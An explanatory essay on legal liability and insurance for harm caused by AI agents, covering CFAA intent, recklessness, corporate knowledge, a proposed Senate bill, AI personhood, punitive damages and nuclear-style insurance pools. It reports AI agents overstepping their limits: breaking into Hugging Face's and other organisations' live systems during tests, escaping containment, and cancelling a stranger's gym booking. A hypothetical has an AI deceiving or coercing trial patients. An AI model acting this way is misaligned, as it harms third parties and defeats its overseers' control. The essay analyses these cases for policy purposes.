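Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases in which a program did more than its sender wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied so fast that it crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction although he had intended no damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent even though the damage caused by Porsche's remote software update was unintended. Both cases help a prosecutor when the damage was unintended, but not when the access was also unintended, because Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers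 and Porsche wanted its update to enter the car.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

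Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the company involved in the first incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. He is right that companies now know what their agents can do. But Congress deliberately set a higher standard than knowledge in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information.

Even the lower standard would be hard to apply, because courts may not treat near-certainty over many test runs as knowledge. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, and a company plans 5,000 runs. The chance that its agents will break into somebody's servers at least once is over 99%. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers is similarly almost certain that a worker will eventually die, but courts don't usually treat it as having knowingly killed him and instead ask whether it took proper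 care.

### Innocent agents

A person can commit a crime through somebody who doesn't understand what is happening. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison, said it was medicine and told her to give it to the baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, while the nurse and the child were innocent agents.

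An AI agent fits this role easily. If Andrew had wanted the stranger removed, a prosecutor could treat the agent's act as his. But the rule requires someone who wanted the harm, as the mother wanted the baby dead. Andrew did not want anyone removed, so he had no guilty intention to combine with the agent's act. The Australian offence of modifying restricted data likewise requires a person to intend the modification and know that it is unauthorised.

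*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a case in which the innocent agents are human. A website called RentAHuman lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One AI agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Suppose an AI agent with an equally lawful goal hires a courier to collect a parcel, and the parcel turns out to be stolen. The courier didn't know, the user didn't ask for a theft, and the software that arranged it cannot be guilty. If the user is anonymous, the police also can't find out what the user intended.

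A developer that sells an agent for booking gym classes wouldn't be guilty as an accomplice either, because it doesn't intend to help or encourage a crime. The law requires that intention of any accomplice, even though the encouragement itself may be slight. An English court has suggested that saying "oh goody" to a man who plans to kill his wife could be enough encouragement.

### Recklessness about a known risk

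People act recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial risk that they have no good reason to take. Recklessness is easier to apply to crimes that consist of causing a result, such as a death. Suppose a manager reads test reports showing that an AI agent exceeds its limits, but still lets it manage a hospital's electricity. If the agent cuts the power and patients die, the manager could be charged with manslaughter in many places, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that he wanted the power cut. Hacking is harder to prosecute as recklessness because the crime is the access itself.

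Recklessness also requires awareness. Shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left some test environments online, although it had told the models they had no internet access. OpenAI had chosen to reduce its safeguards, whereas Anthropic apparently thought the test environments were offline. If no employee knew about the connection, Anthropic was at most careless.

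People who avoid learning the truth are a partial exception. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court said that someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. A manager who cancels a safety test for fear of what it will show might therefore be treated as if they had seen the results, but a manager who never thought of running the test would not.

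Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment whenever they weaken a safeguard, because the record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. But the same record proves that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the decision to weaken the safeguard was reasonable.

### Failing to act

Criminal law seldom punishes people for doing nothing, but someone who creates a danger has to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. An engineer who sees that an agent has escaped and goes home without stopping it is in a similar position, at least if the escape causes damage of a kind the criminal law covers. Andrew behaved much better, because he tried to undo what his agent had done.

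Miller's guilt depended on the fact that he had noticed the fire, so the rule would not cover a laboratory whose staff did not know about an attack until the victim called.

Britain has an omission offence that doesn't depend on what managers knew. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. The offence still requires a person to commit the fraud, so an AI agent's conduct cannot trigger it. A legislature could remove that requirement and create an offence of failing to prevent hacking by an AI agent. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what any employee thought, and a careful company would have a defence. This seems the most promising way to hold a company criminally liable, although it would amount to a fine for negligence.

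### Offences with no mental element

A motorist who speeds because the speedometer is broken still commits an offence. Strict liability offences like this one can apply even when no employee knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation. He had heard about earlier problems, but the offence didn't require that knowledge.

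A legislature would have to create a strict liability offence first, because courts usually assume that a serious crime requires mens rea unless the statute clearly removes it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly requires intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability offences for users who take commonly known risks, and for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. It also proposes a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards, which would require intent.

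Fines without fault seem defensible for companies that sell agents, as they are for companies that sell food. Prison is much harder to justify. A developer can take every known precaution and still release an agent that breaks into a server, and imprisoning its engineers in that case would punish them for bad luck.

### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' mental states to it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after an employee paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

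Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on OpenAI's summer incidents. According to Johnson, he said the result would read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". If employees had broken into Hugging Face for OpenAI, the company would probably be guilty of their crime. But software is not an employee, so there is no intent to attribute to the company. A business that replaces people with agents can therefore reduce its exposure to prosecution as well as to lawsuits.

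Courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court accepted that the bank's knowledge was the total of its employees' knowledge. Suppose one engineer knows that a test environment has a route to the internet, and another knows that the agents inside it exploit such routes. The company could then count as knowing about the danger, though neither engineer did. But other courts have been wary of this approach, and it can't establish an intention that nobody had or knowledge of facts that no employee knew.

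Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further by letting prosecutors prove a company's fault through a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This could apply to a laboratory where everyone has learned to ignore alarms. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still commit the prohibited act, and "agent" means a person or company acting for it.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

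Ohm spoke at a 30 September hearing of a Senate subcommittee that Josh Hawley chairs. One witness described a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. That case needs no new theory of guilt, because the attacker is the criminal. The senators were more concerned with hacks that nobody had ordered. Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hawley compared agents to any other recklessly designed product.

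The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. It covers two groups, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report:

- **Operators**, who run agents, would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call describes this more simply as liability for "reckless deployment".
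- **Developers** would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both groups would face civil and criminal liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute them, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. 葉 does not specify fines or maximum sentences. The CFAA currently allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of reckless damage if the harm is serious enough, and up to ten for intentional damage.

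Accounts differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham wrote on 1 October that they had. A news release from Hawley, distributed by Targeted News Service, called the bill "announced", and on 2 October LaCasse referred to "plans" to introduce it in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Congress has not passed it.

The developer clause would remove the main obstacle to prosecution under the current CFAA, which is the need to prove that somebody intended the access. But "should have known" is the language of negligence, although Hawley has described the bill as aimed at recklessness. The difference matters when the penalty is prison. Anthropic knew that the models it was testing could hack, so its case would depend on whether the misconfiguration meant that it lacked reasonable safeguards. If it did, a single engineer's mistake could make the company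 criminally liable.

The phrase about hacking ability also barely narrows the clause. Any agent that is good at writing software can probably find flaws in it, so nearly every leading developer "should have known" about this ability. The outcome would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and a volunteer who publishes an agent program might face the same test as OpenAI.

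Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. But a technology-neutral law can still leave a gap when a new technology separates the act from the intention. Other Republicans on the subcommittee worried about regulation in general. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said America must keep innovating and not "fall behind China", a position close to President Trump's.

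LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA and imposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. The act already lets victims sue, but only if somebody has violated it, and it excludes claims for negligent software design. A new right to sue would help Hugging Face only if Congress removed those limits.

### Using the system's behaviour as evidence

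A court could also examine the AI system closely and use its findings to judge the people behind it. *Operational Agency*, a March 2026 article by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes this approach. Their proposal is more conservative than the strict liability and no-fault schemes in their earlier work, because it would leave existing law largely in place and give courts a better way to handle evidence.

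They propose that a court look at three features of the system:

- **Goal-directedness**, meaning how far the system's actions served an objective, stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, meaning how the system anticipated the results of its actions, stands in for foresight.
- **Safety architecture**, meaning the limits and checks built into the system, stands in for the standard of care.

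The court then draws a graph of everyone and everything involved, including developers, businesses that fine-tuned the model, deployers, users and other AI systems. Arrows show how each one influenced the next, and the court uses them to divide responsibility among the humans and companies. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court treats the system as if it had agency only to identify the human choices behind its conduct. The system gains no rights and cannot be a defendant.

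In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was innocent and general, so it doesn't prove that the user wanted any copying. Guided by the graph, the court would ask who let the main agent create others and who decided what the smaller agents could download.

In the gym case, the link between Andrew's request and the removal is evidence of goal-directedness. The agent described the removal as a test, which suggests that it anticipated what might happen. It changed another person's booking without a confirmation step, which is evidence about the safety architecture.

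The third kind of evidence is by far the most useful against a human, because a missing confirmation step reflects a decision that a developer made or failed to make. The agent's pursuit of a goal shows only how the software behaved, so a jury can't infer from it that anyone at Anthropic wanted the stranger removed. The method therefore looks better suited to proving carelessness than criminal intent. Its five case studies, which include a self-driving car crash and a price-fixing algorithm, come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, and none is a prosecution for hacking.

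An agent's logs could still help prosecutors prove recklessness. If the same dangerous plan had appeared in the logs for weeks and an engineer had read them, the company could hardly claim it was unaware of the plan. The logs can also help a defendant. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so a human tester with the same instructions might have thought that the three organisations' servers were part of the exercise. A court would need to check whether the models' reasoning reflected the same belief.

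### Making the system a legal person

Roman law held masters responsible for deals made by enslaved people, who were not legal persons. A master could give an enslaved person a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. If the master had ordered a transaction, the other party could claim the whole debt from him. Otherwise, the claim was generally limited to the value of the fund. *Operational Agency* cites this as an early legal fiction, and some proposals for AI personhood work in much the same way.

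Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, whereas it creates companies as a convenient way to organise rights and debts. The liability debate concerns the second kind. An AI agent could own money and be a defendant without anyone deciding whether it resembles a human.

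In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics asking the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 Parliament was asking for new rules to start from the principle that AI systems have no legal personality.

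In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law*. The paper considers how autonomous systems may leave nobody liable for harm, and raises legal personality for some AI systems as a possible but radical answer. It was meant to start a debate and doesn't recommend the change.

The case for personhood is mainly practical. The stranger at the gym could sue the agent without working out whether Andrew, Anthropic or the OpenClaw project was at fault. The agent would need its own money or insurance before it could operate, so a successful claim would bring some compensation. Developers would know how much they stood to lose, which might encourage them to build useful but risky agents.

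Most of these benefits don't require personhood. Motorists in Britain must insure their cars, but the cars aren't legal persons. Courts can even hear cases that name an object as the defendant. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the court had to decide who was entitled to the wine, and nobody thought the casks had done anything wrong. They expect some future AI systems to strain the distinction between persons and objects, but think today's liability cases may be manageable without changing it.

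Personhood could also shield the companies that profit from an agent. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent has a fund of $50,000, and its mistake causes a patient $1 million of harm. If the agent is liable in place of the companies behind it, $950,000 of the patient's harm goes uncompensated. A legislature could keep those companies liable for the rest, but that would remove the limit on losses that makes personhood attractive to developers.

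Punishment is an even weaker reason to give an AI system legal personhood. A fine can change a company's behaviour because it costs the owners money and they can replace the managers. A fine on an AI agent takes money that someone else provided. Deleting the agent achieves little if its developer can start another copy, and retraining it doesn't require a conviction. A court would also have to decide whether a thousand agents running the same model are one defendant or a thousand. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers holding AI agents themselves responsible and rejects it as impractical.

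Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny personhood to AI. These may not fully settle the matter, because an AI system could run a company that is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that some US states' laws would let software control a limited liability company with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. The statutes therefore might not stop someone from putting a company with almost no assets between the software and its victims.

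## Who pays when the loss exceeds what the company can cover?

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Andrew would probably be judgment-proof if his agent seriously injured someone, and so would a company that someone had set up with almost no assets to run an agent. Even the richest AI developers would be judgment-proof if the disaster were large enough.

### Why the threat of liability stops growing

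Suppose a developer wants to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If the loss occurred, the developer would be strictly liable for the full $10 trillion but could pay only $20 billion before running out of money. Its expected payment is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, which is 0.2% of the expected loss.

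Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, far more than it costs. But it would cut the developer's expected payment by only $10 million, so a developer that thought only about money would leave it out. Doubling the possible loss to $20 trillion wouldn't change that decision, because either loss would bankrupt the developer.

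Insurance increases the amount a company can pay, but not by much. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that policies tended to have a maximum of around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

None of this affects most of the harm agents have done so far. A large developer could easily pay for the damage from the Hugging Face attack, and the difficulty there is proving the claim.

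### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. A court would add these damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm related to a possible catastrophe.

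In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the harm was so limited, because it could not have been confident beforehand that a system that deceives or coerces patients would do no worse.

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one claimant's share (S):

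S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss of the kind that courts can compensate.
- EP measures how far preventing this claimant's injury would also prevent the disaster, and EA is the average for all the compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the claimant's risk also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2.

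Suppose N is the $10 billion from the earlier example, the expected loss to patients is $100 million, and one patient loses $2 million. If her injury is typical, EP ÷ EA is 1, and she would receive 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, in punitive damages. If the patients' actual losses matched the expected total, the developer would pay them $10 billion altogether, and the $100 million safeguard would save it about $5 billion. Preventing half of the patients' injuries without making a disaster less likely would not reduce the $10 billion, because each remaining patient's share would double.

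This approach would suit the Hugging Face attack, because better containment would have prevented the attack and would also make a worse escape less likely. It would suit the gym case less well, because a rule about other people's bookings does little to prevent a catastrophe. Hugging Face would still need to win an ordinary claim before a court could add anything to it.

#### When the award is also too large

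Weil says that a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should pay punitive damages equal to a millionth of the loss extinction would cause. At $10 million a life, and counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that is $80 billion. The developer in the example has $20 billion, so these damages would bankrupt it too.

The problem is worse when accidents are rare. If the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the expected loss to patients would be $10 million instead of $100 million. If it did go wrong, under the formula, the same patient would receive $2 billion, and all the patients together would receive $100 billion.

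Some catastrophes may also come without a near miss, as Weil accepts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Weil also worries that developers might eliminate all the small harms without making a disaster any less likely, in which case they would pay nothing.

Juries would have to estimate N from what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. Weil thinks their estimates need only be right on average. Even that may be difficult, because if one expert puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and another at one in a billion, their figures for N differ by a factor of a million.

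#### Constitutional limits

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, so a careful developer normally wouldn't owe them. A state legislature could remove that requirement, but not the limits that the Supreme Court has found in the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the patient's $200 million is 100 times her loss.

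In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Stier explains in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* that each claimant may receive only their own share, because the others can sue separately. Weil's formula divides the total into shares, but most of the risk it divides is to billions of strangers, so the patient's own share is tiny.

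Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to adopt his proposal on their own. He thinks a statute might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies need fair notice of what they may owe. A statute would not obviously resolve the objection about strangers.

### How nuclear operators share the cost

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. Its answer was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the act divides the cost of an accident at a commercial reactor:

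| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The two layers total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. For the first layer, the act requires operators to buy as much insurance as insurers are willing to sell. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

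The act also makes the operator's cover pay whether the plant's owner, the reactor's designer or the maker of a valve was responsible, so a victim doesn't need to work out which of them it was. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless.

This worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

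No American accident has reached the second layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

### Would a nuclear-style pool work for AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that lawmakers should combine clear liability for AI harm with compulsory insurance. Insurers would have their own money at risk, so they would study the dangers and press for safer designs, though Trout doesn't expect them to replace regulators.

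An insurance pool is easy to organise because there are few leading developers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, as nuclear operators do for damage to their own plants. If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the others could owe what it could not pay. Each developer would therefore have a strong reason to check how its competitors run their tests.

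Having so few developers also makes the pool fragile. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. They might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money, because a disaster caused by one company's model could destroy confidence in the whole industry. Reactor owners are less exposed to this risk because people still need electricity after an accident.

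A meltdown at a reactor in Pennsylvania also doesn't cause another one in Texas, whereas a flaw in a popular model is present wherever customers use it. Regulators know where each reactor is and who holds its licence, but they can't list every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

Channelling also needs an adjustment. The nuclear operator resembles the deployer of an AI agent, and the reactor's designer resembles the developer. If lawmakers copied the act exactly, a hospital would pay for its scheduling agent's mistakes and the agent's developer would be protected. It makes more sense for the developer to pay, because it usually has more money and more control over the model's behaviour.

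### What insurers cover now

Most insurance against harm by AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI. Whether such a policy pays depends on how a court classifies the loss.

Insurers are now excluding AI from business liability cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

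Some insurers sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re, for example, emphasises models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasises false output and wider AI liability. The comparison relies mainly on what insurers say in public, so it can't show which claims they would pay.

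The specialist policies have limits of up to $50 million. That would be plenty for one patient's death, but it is a tenth of the insurance a nuclear plant must carry. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

#### One flaw, a thousand claims

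Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance of a $10 million claim this year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the hospitals' risks are independent, it will almost certainly have fewer than 30 claims, so $300 million in reserve is enough. If all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer might owe $10 billion.

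Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the business of supplying models to companies. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. That protects the insurer, but it would remove cover for many cases of harm caused by an AI system's own conduct. A hospital could insure its agent and then discover that the policy doesn't apply because the fault was in the model. To decide whether the model was at fault, an investigator might have to run the same prompts on it without the hospital's software, which is possible only with good logs.

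#### Safety as a condition of cover

Insurers can also refuse to cover unsafe agents. American fire insurers did something similar with electrical equipment. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test it, and the laboratory's mark became, in practice, a condition of getting insurance. Building codes later relied on the mark.

Trout and colleagues want standards for agents to work in the same way. One possible condition is the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: process material from untrusted sources, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that reads websites, logs in to its user's accounts and changes bookings would break this rule by doing all three. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard requires agents to pass performance tests every quarter, whereas the older general standards require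 or recommend testing but set no pass mark.

Insurers are better suited to this work when nobody intended the harm. They struggle to price criminal misuse, because criminals adapt and don't lose their own insurance when they attack somebody else. Insurers can check for missing safeguards.

### Compulsory insurance, funds and caps

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Like motor insurance, it would guarantee victims at least some money, and riskier companies would pay higher premiums. But a law that requires more cover than insurers will sell effectively bans the activity. If legislators required $1 billion of cover for every hospital agent while the specialist policies stopped at $50 million, hospitals would have to stop using agents. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this problem by tying the requirement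 to the amount of cover available.

A compensation fund can pay people without a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The oil fund pays when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company.

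The oil fund is the better model for AI agents. It would help victims who don't know whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face was in that position for five days in July 2026. The fund would also keep developers liable, so they would still have a reason to prevent harm. Participation would have to be compulsory, because the safest developers would otherwise leave to avoid subsidising the rest. Fair contributions would be hard to set at first, because nobody has much data on how often agents cause harm.

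Caps are more controversial. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that a cap could persuade developers to accept strict rules on documenting safety, but they point out that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because the industry benefits from a risky activity without paying its full cost. Supporters answer that victims get a more certain source of money and may be paid sooner.

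Bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so how much a legal cap matters depends on where legislators set it. The table applies several rules to the developer with $20 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss.

| Rule | Money available after the disaster | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strict liability | $20 billion | $20 million |
| The same, plus $10 billion of insurance | $30 billion | $30 million |
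| A cap of $16 billion | $16 billion | $16 million |
| A pool of five such developers, if all can still pay | $100 billion | $100 million across the pool |
| Punitive damages in smaller cases | $20 billion or less | Up to $10 billion |

The cap hardly changes the result here, because the developer could never have paid more than $20 billion. A $1 billion cap would be much worse, because it would excuse the developer from paying $14 billion of a $15 billion loss that it could have covered in full. A fixed cap also becomes a bigger subsidy as the company grows richer.

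Even the pool would cover only 1% of the disaster's cost, so taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for AI companies, charge them fees, and spend the money on research into reducing the risks it covers. Taxpayers would get something in return for bearing the risk, but someone would still have to estimate that risk to set the fees.

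Haykel suggests limiting immunity by type of claimant. A developer that passed an audit could be immune from claims by customers, who chose to use its agent, but remain liable to third parties. This is better than a general cap because third parties never agreed to the agent's use.

### Contracts that pass the bill to someone smaller

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else for a loss. If a developer's standard contract makes customers indemnify it, the customers may end up paying even under a rule that channels liability to the developer. Trout and colleagues note that channelling generally controls only whom the victim can sue, so the developer can still try to recover the money from others.

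Suppose a small clinic with $300,000 agrees to indemnify the developer of its AI agent, and the agent causes a patient a $5 million injury. The patient recovers $5 million from the developer, which demands it from the clinic. The clinic pays $300,000 and closes. The developer still bears $4.7 million, so the indemnity is worth little for large injuries. It matters more when a flaw causes a $5,000 loss at each of 1,000 clinics. Each clinic can afford to reimburse the developer, which then ends up paying nothing and has little reason to fix the flaw.

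Some American states let the patient collect from each company only the share of her damages that matches its share of the blame, which leaves her worse off when one of them can't pay. If a jury put 80% of the fault for her $5 million loss on the clinic and 20% on the developer, she would get $1 million from the developer but only the $300,000 the clinic can pay, and lose the other $3.7 million. In states that let her collect everything from either defendant, the developer bears the risk that the clinic can't pay.

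Legislators could make an indemnity unenforceable where it requires a customer to cover losses caused by faults in the developer's own model. Many American states already have a similar rule for construction, which stops a builder from making a subcontractor pay for the builder's carelessness. A clinic using the developer's agent would still pay for its own mistakes, such as giving the agent access to records it didn't need.

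### Developers with no revenue and no control

A developer that publishes a model's weights for free has no income from the model to pay for insurance, and it can't show an insurer how people use the model. The ARCH Act would make such developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, but a university laboratory could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Some publishers of model weights are large companies with other income, and they could buy insurance before a release if anyone would sell it. An insurer would probably refuse or charge a great deal, because it would have to cover years of use by strangers who may have removed the safeguards. Compulsory insurance could therefore end many free releases. Victims may also be unable to collect from even a rich overseas developer if it has no assets that their courts can reach.

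Legislators could instead require insurance from businesses that run downloaded models for customers, since those businesses have revenue and can monitor what the agents do. This requirement would not apply to people who run a model at home. A compensation fund could pay their victims, with money from a levy on companies that sell AI services or rent out computing power. Those companies would object, with some reason, that they were paying for harm caused by models they neither made nor ran.
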